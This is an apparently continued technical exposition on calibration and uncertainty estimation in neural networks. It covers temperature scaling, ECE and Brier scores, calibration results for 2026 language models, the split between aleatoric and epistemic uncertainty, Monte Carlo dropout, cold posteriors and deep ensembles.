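A short calculation shows what the search is looking for. Write $\beta = 1/T$. The average log loss over $n$ held-out examples changes with $\beta$ at the rate

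$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_k p_k(x_i)\,z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\Big)$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ on example $i$ and $p_k$ is the softmax probability at the current temperature. The inner sum is the logit the correct class would have on average if the probabilities were true, and $z_{iy_i}$ is the one it has. At the best temperature the two averages match. Suppose 100 held-out inputs all have logits of 5, 2 and 0, and the correct class is the first for 77 of them, the second for 17 and the third for 6. The correct class then has an average logit of 4.19. At $T=1$ the probabilities imply 4.83, which is too high, and at $T=2$ they imply 4.17, so the best temperature is just under 2.

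This search is quick because it involves only one number and the loss has no local minima that could trap it. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best temperature as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the method pushes every confidence towards 100%. A very accurate network can make no mistakes by luck if the held-out set is small. For that case, Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at 1 or above, so that the correction can only lower confidence.

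Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling against several more flexible methods. In matrix scaling, the new logits are $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a full table of $K \times K$ weights and $b$ a list of $K$ offsets. Vector scaling allows only one weight and one offset per class. The ECEs, in per cent and with 15 bins, were:

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
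| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| Reuters news, 3-layer network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

On the Reuters articles, the network was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct. On the image sets, temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did best, although vector and matrix scaling both include it as a special case and could have found the same solution. Vector scaling nearly did, since its learned weights were almost identical across classes. Guo and colleagues concluded that a network's miscalibration is simple and consists mostly of uniform overconfidence.

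Matrix scaling failed because it has too many parameters for the data, so it overfits the held-out set as a large network overfits its training set. It fits 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images when there are 100 classes, and about a million parameters to 25,000 images for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It can also change the network's answers, and it raised the CIFAR-100 network's error from 27.8% to 38.8%. Later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by constraining it carefully, but Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes an answer. Anyone who wants more flexibility without risking accuracy therefore has to use a non-linear method.

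### Calibrated and still useless

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is zero, but it is useless for choosing which cases to send to a doctor because it gives them all the same number. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, describe a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. This model is badly calibrated, but flagging every answer with confidence below 0.85 would catch all its mistakes.

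The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It is sensitive both to calibration and to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time scores $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. A second model gives 0.9 to half its answers and 0.5 to the rest, and is right 90% and 50% of the time. It has the same accuracy and the same expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its Brier score is 0.17. A low ECE is therefore of little use unless the confidences also vary with the difficulty of the input.

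Calibration also depends on both the model and the data distribution. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test examples all come from the same distribution. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 to both daytime and night-time images, and is right on 90% of the daytime ones and 60% of the night-time ones. If daytime images are twice as common as night-time ones, its accuracy is 80% and it is perfectly calibrated. If a pure covariate shift makes night-time images twice as common as daytime ones, its accuracy falls to 70% while its confidence stays at 0.8, so it is no longer calibrated.

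Semantic shift is worse for calibration because every answer the network can give for an unknown object is wrong. A calibrated confidence would be zero, but with ten classes, temperature scaling cannot bring it below 10%. Ovadia and colleagues, who also tested ensembles, found in 2019 that better calibration on familiar data does not necessarily carry over to shifted data, a result that Minderer and colleagues cite.

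The ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a network makes 50 predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 35 are right. If the two groups go into separate bins, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in each, so the ECE is 0.10. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, and the ECE is zero because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel.

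Very narrow bins cause the opposite error. If each prediction has its own bin, the accuracy in every bin is either 0 or 1. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidence $p$, the average gap is then $p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$. This is 0.32 for a model at 0.8 but only 0.095 for one at 0.95, although the true calibration error of both is zero. Bins that are too narrow therefore unfairly favor more accurate models. Minderer and colleagues saw this in closely related image classifiers. After temperature scaling, whether the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depended only on the number of bins. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same bins.

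### Newer image classifiers

The 2017 finding suggested that networks would become less trustworthy as they became more accurate. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues at Google tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate classifiers were also among the best calibrated, particularly those in the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer families. Neither family relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in LeNet and ResNet. Both were still better calibrated than the other families after every network had received temperature scaling.

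Within most families, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they were mostly better calibrated on photographs damaged by blur, pixelation and similar effects. All the networks lost accuracy and calibration as the damage increased, though the two newer families lost calibration more slowly. The test sets also included drawings and sculptures of the familiar objects. Because all of these sets show known classes, the results are encouraging about covariate shift but don't show how the networks handle objects from unknown classes.

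More training data did not account for the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-based network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had ECEs of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Model size did not explain the differences between families either, so the researchers speculate that architecture is the most likely cause.

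They also asked which network to choose when one is more accurate and another better calibrated. They let each network decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every rate of declined answers up to 70%. Differences in ECE between good modern classifiers can thus be too small to matter in practice, at least under these penalties.

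### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a softmax over every token in its vocabulary at each step. When the answer to a question is a single letter from A to D, the probability of that letter is a confidence in the same sense as before. Language models also have a temperature, but users mostly set it by hand to make the text more or less varied. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature always increases a classifier's uncertainty, but show by example that this can fail for text. If the likelier first word allows many continuations and the less likely one allows only one, the model picks the less likely word more often at a higher temperature, which can make the whole text less varied.

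After their initial training on text, language models are often reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which tends to damage calibration even where accuracy improves. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documents this effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who cite the report, attribute part of the effect to the conversational format, because instruction-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. Benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer may add to the problem, since they reward guessing.

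Plaut and colleagues tested how well a chat model's maximum softmax probability (MSP) indicates whether its answer is right. They gave 14 models questions from five multiple-choice datasets, with two phrasings of the instructions, and recorded the MSP at the token that held the answer. The models were consistently overconfident, and more accurate models were not detectably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be chance with 14 models. But right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this difference grew with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83). Falcon 7B answered 29% of the questions correctly, and its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 52%, close to guessing, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% correctly and had an AUROC of 86%.

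Post-training therefore seems to distort a model's information about its own errors without erasing it. That information is also easy to use. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 labelled questions to set an MSP threshold below which the models declined to answer. This substantially improved scores under rules that deducted one or two points for a wrong answer. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems that reason at length before answering.

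### The models of 2026

Developers of leading models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. Outsiders often cannot see the token probabilities of commercial models, so they ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and the answer can depend on how they phrase the request. A model's stated confidence may also be well calibrated when its token probabilities are not, or vice versa.

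ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed exact arithmetic or a mental simulation of moving objects, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guesses at random and gives 25% each time gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and GPT-5 at its standard setting 0.117. One human volunteer, with a minute per question and access to the internet, scored 0.105.

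A model can get a good Brier score from high accuracy alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was better, so its varying confidence carried information. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

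Results are less favourable on harder tasks, such as filling gaps in proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that even the best models tested on this task were not well calibrated. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.13. These values are above the 0.04 to 0.10 that Guo and colleagues found typical of uncorrected networks in 2017, though the tasks are very different. At the top confidence level, where a threshold would matter most, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, but still 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

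The largest errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Its organisers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety report a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them, giving large gaps more weight than ECE does. (In the example with 60 and 40 predictions, it would be 0.12 instead of 0.11.) According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the most accurate model in August 2025 got 25.3% right with a calibration error of 50%. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures for February 2026, when the leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 45.9% right, about 20 points more, but still had a calibration error of 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% right with an error of 46%, and GPT-5 Pro got 31.6% right with an error of 49%.

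Part of that error comes from the way the questions were chosen. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models of the time answered wrongly, or no better than chance. A model that is calibrated on questions in general will look overconfident on a set selected because it got them wrong. This should affect later models less, but they are trained on similar data and probably make some of the same mistakes. The answer key also has errors. The wiki article cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the correct answer to such a question is marked wrong, so it scores worse on both accuracy and calibration.

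*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a preprint from the company Toryx, tests newer models. On a quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 97.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. These are averages over 102 answers per model, and matching averages can hide errors that cancel, as in the single-bin example. In a separate test, the models had to find facts in a folder of financial documents padded with irrelevant files, and accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 80.5%. Sánchez warns that several of his conclusions about this test depend on how the automatic grader marked the answers. He also reports that the models' confidence in this test was the same for right and wrong answers.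 If so, no temperature or threshold could have separated them.

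## Two kinds of uncertainty and the Bayesian estimate of them

Even when a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, the user can't tell from it why the model is unsure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the example of a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may put it at 20% but have so little data that the figure could easily be wrong. The 50% forecast reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more examples of the same sort. The doubt about the 20% figure reflects epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right, and more examples would reduce it.

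Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide at once. It matters when the agent has other options, such as collecting more labels, which helps if the uncertainty is epistemic but wastes money if it is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty should also rise on inputs unlike the training data, which is why safety researchers took an interest in it.

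### Splitting the entropy

The most widely used way to separate the two relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A certain answer has an entropy of 0 bits and a 50/50 answer an entropy of 1 bit. Now suppose that many models $\theta$ fit the training data $D$ about equally well, and that the system averages their predictions. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

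$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y|x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y|x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\,|\,x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The expected entropy is how unsure the models are individually, on average. The mutual information $I$ is how much the true label would be expected to tell an observer about which model is right. It is large when the models disagree. With two equally plausible models and two classes, the same average can hide very different situations:

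| Model A | Model B | Average | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When both models give 50/50, they agree that the two labels are equally likely, so seeing the label would not favour either model. If one gives 100/0 and the other 0/100, a single label shows which prediction is right. A user who sees only the averaged confidence can't tell these cases apart, because it is 50/50 in both.

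According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), the formula builds on 1950s work in Bayesian experimental design, and Gal and colleagues connected it to the two kinds of uncertainty in 2017. The formula is easy to compute from a set of plausible models, but getting those models is hard.

### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all the weights $W$. The designer starts with a prior $p(W)$, often a bell curve centred on zero, and updates it with Bayes' rule after seeing the training inputs $X$ and labels $Y$:

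$$p(W|X,Y) = \frac{p(Y|X,W)\,p(W)}{p(Y|X)}$$

The result is the posterior. It favours weights that make the observed labels likely. For a new input $x$, the network averages the predictions of all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y|x,X,Y) = \int p(y|x,W)\,p(W|X,Y)\,dW$$

Suppose only two settings of the weights are possible, with equal prior probabilities. The training labels have probability 0.02 under the first setting and 0.01 under the second, so the settings have posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the first setting gives a new image a 90% chance of showing a cat and the second gives it a 30% chance, the average prediction, weighted by these posterior probabilities, is 70%.

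The calculation is infeasible for a real network because the denominator $p(Y|X)$ is an average over every possible setting of the weights and has no closed-form solution. Trying ten values for each weight would take $10^{100}$ evaluations for a network with 100 weights, and image classifiers have millions. Every practical method therefore approximates the posterior.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) separates uncertainty about which model in a chosen family is best from uncertainty about whether the family is the right one. A Bayesian neural network with a fixed architecture averages only over weights, so even an exact posterior would cover only the first kind.

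### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero for each training example, to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The system runs the same input through the network many times, dropping a new random selection of units each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures epistemic uncertainty. The method works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining.

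Their justification uses variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(W)$ and adjusts $q$ to be as close to it as possible. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Writing out the divergence with Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W|X,Y)\big) = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(Y|X,W)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big) + \log p(Y|X)$$

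The infeasible term $p(Y|X)$ is now a constant that does not depend on $q$, so the search for the best $q$ can ignore it. Gal and Ghahramani chose a $q$ in which each weight matrix is a fixed matrix with some of its columns randomly set to zero, which is what dropout does to a network. They estimated the first term on the right with one random draw per example, which turns it into the ordinary dropout training loss. The second term becomes, approximately, a penalty on large weights. Standard dropout training with weight decay therefore already minimises this divergence. (The posterior in their proof belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a distribution directly on functions and that a Bayesian network can approximate.)

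The argument shows that dropout finds the best approximation to the posterior within one restricted family, but not that this approximation is close to the posterior. Most of the later objections concern how close it is.

Gal and Ghahramani first tested how the spread behaves by training networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and having them continue the curve. Far beyond the data, a network with dropout switched off made a senseless prediction with high confidence. With dropout on, the prediction was no better, but the spread was wide. The spread kept growing with distance in ReLU networks but levelled off in networks that used tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. The uncertainty far from the data therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of activation function.

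They also gave a digit classifier twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. The outputs of 100 passes varied enormously on the two images it called 5. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a system should ask a person for the label in such a case.

This averaging can lower a ReLU classifier's confidence far from the data, which tends to 100% in the theorem by Hein and colleagues. Each pass's confidence still tends to 100%, but different passes may predict different classes. If 80% of them predict one class and 20% another, the average confidence tends to 80%. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only to the extent that the passes predict different classes.

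Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten standard regression datasets. Dropout had the lowest or equal lowest average error on nine datasets and the best log-likelihood on all ten. Log-likelihood measures how much probability a model assigns to the true values, so it penalises both poor predictions and predicted spreads that are too wide or too narrow. The test examples were random samples from the same datasets as the training examples, so the comparison does not show how well dropout works under a distribution shift.

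The spread also helped a simulated agent explore a small two-dimensional world. The agent chose each action from a single random pass, which led it to try actions whose value was still unclear. It reached a set level of reward within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored at random. The first agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still choosing actions at random instead of using what it had learned.

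### Both kinds of uncertainty in computer vision

Dropout's spread covers only epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, added the aleatoric part by having the network predict its own noise. For a task such as estimating the distance to each point in a photograph, the network puts out an estimate $\hat y$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each pixel, and training minimises

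$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

No one has to label the photographs with the right amount of uncertainty, because the loss teaches it. If the estimate is off by 2 metres, a variance of 1 costs 2.0, a variance of 4 costs 1.19 and a variance of 16 costs 1.51. The cheapest variance equals the squared error. The network learns to predict a high variance where it usually makes large errors, and those pixels then have less influence on its training. (In the experiments Kendall and Gal used a version with absolute errors, which worked better.)

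With dropout on, each pass predicts a value and its noise variance. The total variance is the variance of the predicted values across passes, which is the epistemic part, plus the average predicted noise variance. If three passes predict that a wall is 4, 5 and 6 metres away, each with a noise variance of 1, the epistemic part is 0.67 and the total is 1.67.

The gains in accuracy were small. CamVid is a set of road scenes in which the network has to label every pixel. The standard score, the overlap between predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, rose from 67.1% to 67.4% with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2% with epistemic uncertainty and 67.5% with both. Kendall and Gal concluded that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, so modelling aleatoric uncertainty helps more.

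They then tested whether the two measures behave as their definitions require. They trained on a quarter, half or all of a dataset, and also tested the networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. Make3D is a set of photographs with distances measured by laser. The units differ between the two tasks, so only figures for the same task are comparable:

| Task and training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
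|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, ¼ of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance, ½ of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Distance, all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Distance, all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling, ¼ of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Labelling, ½ of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Labelling, all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling, all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

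Epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose on the unfamiliar indoor scenes, almost ninefold in the labelling task. Aleatoric uncertainty showed no trend with the amount of data. On the indoor scenes, it did not increase for distances but more than doubled in the labelling task, although Kendall and Gal concluded that it does not increase on unfamiliar data. The separation was also imperfect when they modelled only one kind of uncertainty, because either kind alone ranked the pixels in much the same way. They took this as a sign that each partly makes up for the absence of the other.

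Kendall and Gal open their paper with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that the system could probably have avoided the crash if it had assigned high uncertainty to that prediction. But their own network took 150 milliseconds to process an image in one pass, and running 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or about 7.5 seconds. They left a real-time version to future research.

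### Objections to dropout

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout's spread need not shrink as data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should. A small case shows why. Suppose a network has to learn one number from noisy measurements that average 10. Its output is the sum of 100 equal weights $w$, and dropout removes each with probability ½. The outputs then have a mean of $50w$ and a variance of $25w^2$, and apart from a constant for the noise, training minimises

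$$(10-50w)^2 + 25w^2$$

The best weight is 0.198, which gives outputs with a mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 0.99. This calculation does not depend on the number of measurements, so dropout gives a standard deviation of 0.99 after either 100 or 10,000 measurements. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 2 and the prior is very wide, the true posterior has a standard deviation of 0.2 after 100 measurements and 0.02 after 10,000.

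One reply is that the dropout rate is part of $q$, so the designer can fit it to the data, and a lower rate gives a smaller spread. In practice, though, designers have often set the rate by hand. Experiments also weaken the objection for real networks. Kendall and Gal kept the rate at 0.2, and quadrupling the data still cut the epistemic variance by 64% in one task and 31% in the other, evidently because a large network can learn weights that make it less sensitive to dropout. But nothing guarantees that the spread shrinks as fast as it should.

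Foong and colleagues raised a different problem in 2019. If a network has seen two separate clusters of data, it should be less certain between them than inside them. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout at rate $r$ on its hidden units, the variance of the output at $x$ is

$$r(1-r)\sum_k w_k^2\,\max(0,\,a_k x + b_k)^2$$

Each term in the sum is a convex function of $x$, so the sum is also convex, and a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. If the variance is 0.1 at both clusters, it can't exceed 0.1 anywhere between them, however wide the gap. The carbon dioxide test could not have revealed this because it used inputs beyond the edge of the data, where a convex function can grow. Deeper networks can in principle have a higher variance in the gap, but Foong and colleagues found that similar failures often persisted in practice. Exact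 Bayesian inference did not show the problem, so the approximation is the cause.

Deep ensembles, the main rival to dropout, take their spread from several networks trained separately. Another option is to start from one trained network with weights $\theta^*$ and look for changes that leave its answers on the training data alone. For a small change $v$, the output is approximately

$$f(x,\theta^*+v) \approx f(x,\theta^*) + J(x)\,v$$

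where $J(x)$ records how strongly each weight affects the output at $x$. The method samples only changes with $J(x_i)\,v = 0$ for every training input $x_i$, and measures how much they move the prediction on a new input. Its spread covers the ways in which the network could be wrong about the new input while still explaining everything it has seen. Take a model with two weights and output $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, trained on the single input (1, 0). Only $\theta_2$ can change without affecting that answer. If $\theta_2$ varies with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction has a spread of 0 at (1, 0) and 3 at (1, 3).

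The approximation holds only near $\theta^*$, and a large network has too many permitted changes to store, so the calculation needs further shortcuts. The spread also depends on how far the prior lets the weights move. Doubling the prior's standard deviation doubles every spread, so without further calibration the method can rank inputs by uncertainty but cannot provide meaningful error bars.

### When the true posterior predicts worse

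The objections to dropout assume that a better approximation to the posterior would give better predictions. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, cast doubt on this. They sampled carefully from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move through the space of weights and visit each region in proportion to its probability. The averaged predictions were consistently worse than those of a single network from ordinary training. Predictions improved greatly when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

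$$p_T(W|X,Y) \propto p(W|X,Y)^{1/T}$$

In the example with posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, a temperature of ½ squares both and rescales them to 4/5 and 1/5, as if the network had seen each training example twice. Such a "cold posterior" overcounts the evidence, which violates Bayes' rule. Wenzel and colleagues asked how more accurate approximations of the posterior would help if the true posterior is poor.

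Later explanations mostly attribute the effect to the model of the data rather than to Bayes' rule. Aitchison pointed to how researchers build benchmarks. If they keep an image only when several people agree on its label, that label is stronger evidence than one person's opinion. If three people label an image independently and agree, the probability of the label should be cubed in the calculation, which corresponds to a temperature of ⅓ on the data. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this accounts for only part of the effect.

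Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, identified data augmentation as the main cause of the effect, which disappeared when they switched augmentation off. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirror images. It has no straightforward place in Bayes' rule because the copies are not independent examples. On a set of film reviews that Wenzel and colleagues had also used, the posterior at $T=1$ beat both an ordinary network and an ensemble of 50. Izmailov and colleagues add that a different temperature may still help under distribution shift.

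Noci and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, could produce the cold posterior effect with any one of the three factors in the title, which suggests that it has no single cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that, whatever the cause, the effect appears only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data too loosely. The quality of a posterior depends on the prior and the data model, and the standard choices for neural networks are often poor. Computing the posterior more exactly will not fix a poor choice, so this explanation is only partly reassuring for someone who wants trustworthy uncertainty estimates.

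### Whether the split is coherent

A more basic dispute is whether "aleatoric" and "epistemic" name two definite things. *JUCAL* (2026) uses the distinction but concedes that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements. An X-ray may leave two diagnoses equally likely no matter how many X-rays the model has trained on, but a blood test could distinguish them. Kirchhof and colleagues argued in 2025 that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other, and that the split is too narrow for chatbots. When a user asks an ambiguous question, more training data may not help, but the chatbot can remove the uncertainty by asking what the user meant.

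Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many distinct quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the expected entropy in the formula above. The expected entropy is only the model's current estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and this estimate can be very poor.

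Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to every possible bias of a coin. It predicts heads with 50% probability, so its total entropy is 1 bit. The expected entropy, averaged over all biases, is 0.72 bits, and the remaining 0.28 bits are the formula's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Enough tosses would remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 bits are a reasonable average over the possible biases, but can be far off for a particular coin. The error is largest when data are scarce, which is when a user would most want to know how much is left to learn.

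Their alternative starts with a decision-maker who specifies a loss for each action and outcome. Her uncertainty is the loss she expects from the action that looks best to her. This equals the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is log loss. The reducible part is how much she expects further data to lower this uncertainty, which depends on what data she will collect and how her model learns from them. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction that a realistic amount would bring.

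They still find mutual information useful for choosing which examples to label next. In their experiments, it led to more accurate models than total entropy did, although it was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that it works because it tracks how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. But they warn against using any of these numbers to judge whether a model is trustworthy, because all of them are computed from the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Only a comparison with outside data can show whether the uncertainty estimates are good.

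## Ensembles of networks and the first large test under shift

In December 2016, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind proposed a way to get a spread of plausible models without approximating a posterior. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, they trained the same network several times from different random starting weights, forming a deep ensemble, and averaged the predictions. The networks never interact, so an engineer with enough hardware can train them all at once, using almost the same code as for a single network.

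### The recipe

Each member needs a loss that rewards honest probabilities, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the label and $\ell(p,y)$ the loss for predicting $p$ when the label turns out to be $y$. The rule is proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ell(q,y)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ell(p,y)\big] \quad \text{for every } p,$$

with equality only when $p = q$. Suppose rain has a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who states 70% has an expected log loss of 0.61, and one who states 90% has 0.76, so exaggeration costs her something. Under the absolute error $|p-y|$, which is not proper, 70% costs 0.42, 90% costs 0.34 and a flat 100% costs only 0.30, so she does best by claiming certainty. The log loss and the Brier score are both proper, which means that most classifiers already meet this requirement. For regression, Lakshminarayanan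 and colleagues had each network predict a mean and a variance, with the same kind of loss that Kendall and Gal used a few months later.

The members differ in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. Bagging, an older technique, also gives each member a different random resample of the training set. A resample of $N$ examples drawn with replacement contains, on average, a fraction $1-(1-1/N)^N \approx 63\%$ of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse, and networks usually improve with more data, so every member trained on the full set.

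Adversarial training is an optional step. For each training image, the algorithm makes a copy in which every pixel is shifted by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on both versions. This helped with handwritten digits. With house numbers, it helped when there was only one network, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. Later researchers mostly left it out.

Finally, the system averages the members' probabilities. As with dropout's passes, the average can show low confidence even when every member's confidence is high, if the members predict different classes.

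### Ensembles against dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared five-network ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on the ten regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used. The ensembles had better log-likelihood on eight datasets, though the difference was tiny on about half of the ten. Dropout had lower average error on eight. They suggest this is because the ensembles were trained to produce good probabilities rather than to minimize squared error.

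The ImageNet experiment did not include dropout. A single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. The log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then to 0.79, so most of the improvement came from going from one network to five.

The tests on unknown classes mattered more for safety. One gave a digit classifier printed letters from notMNIST, and another gave a house-number classifier images of objects from CIFAR-10. Adding networks raised the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on the letters much faster than adding passes raised dropout's. For some letters, dropout still assigned almost all the probability to a single class. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. On a mix of digits and letters, many of dropout's most confident answers were wrong, while the ensemble's were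 much more reliable.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

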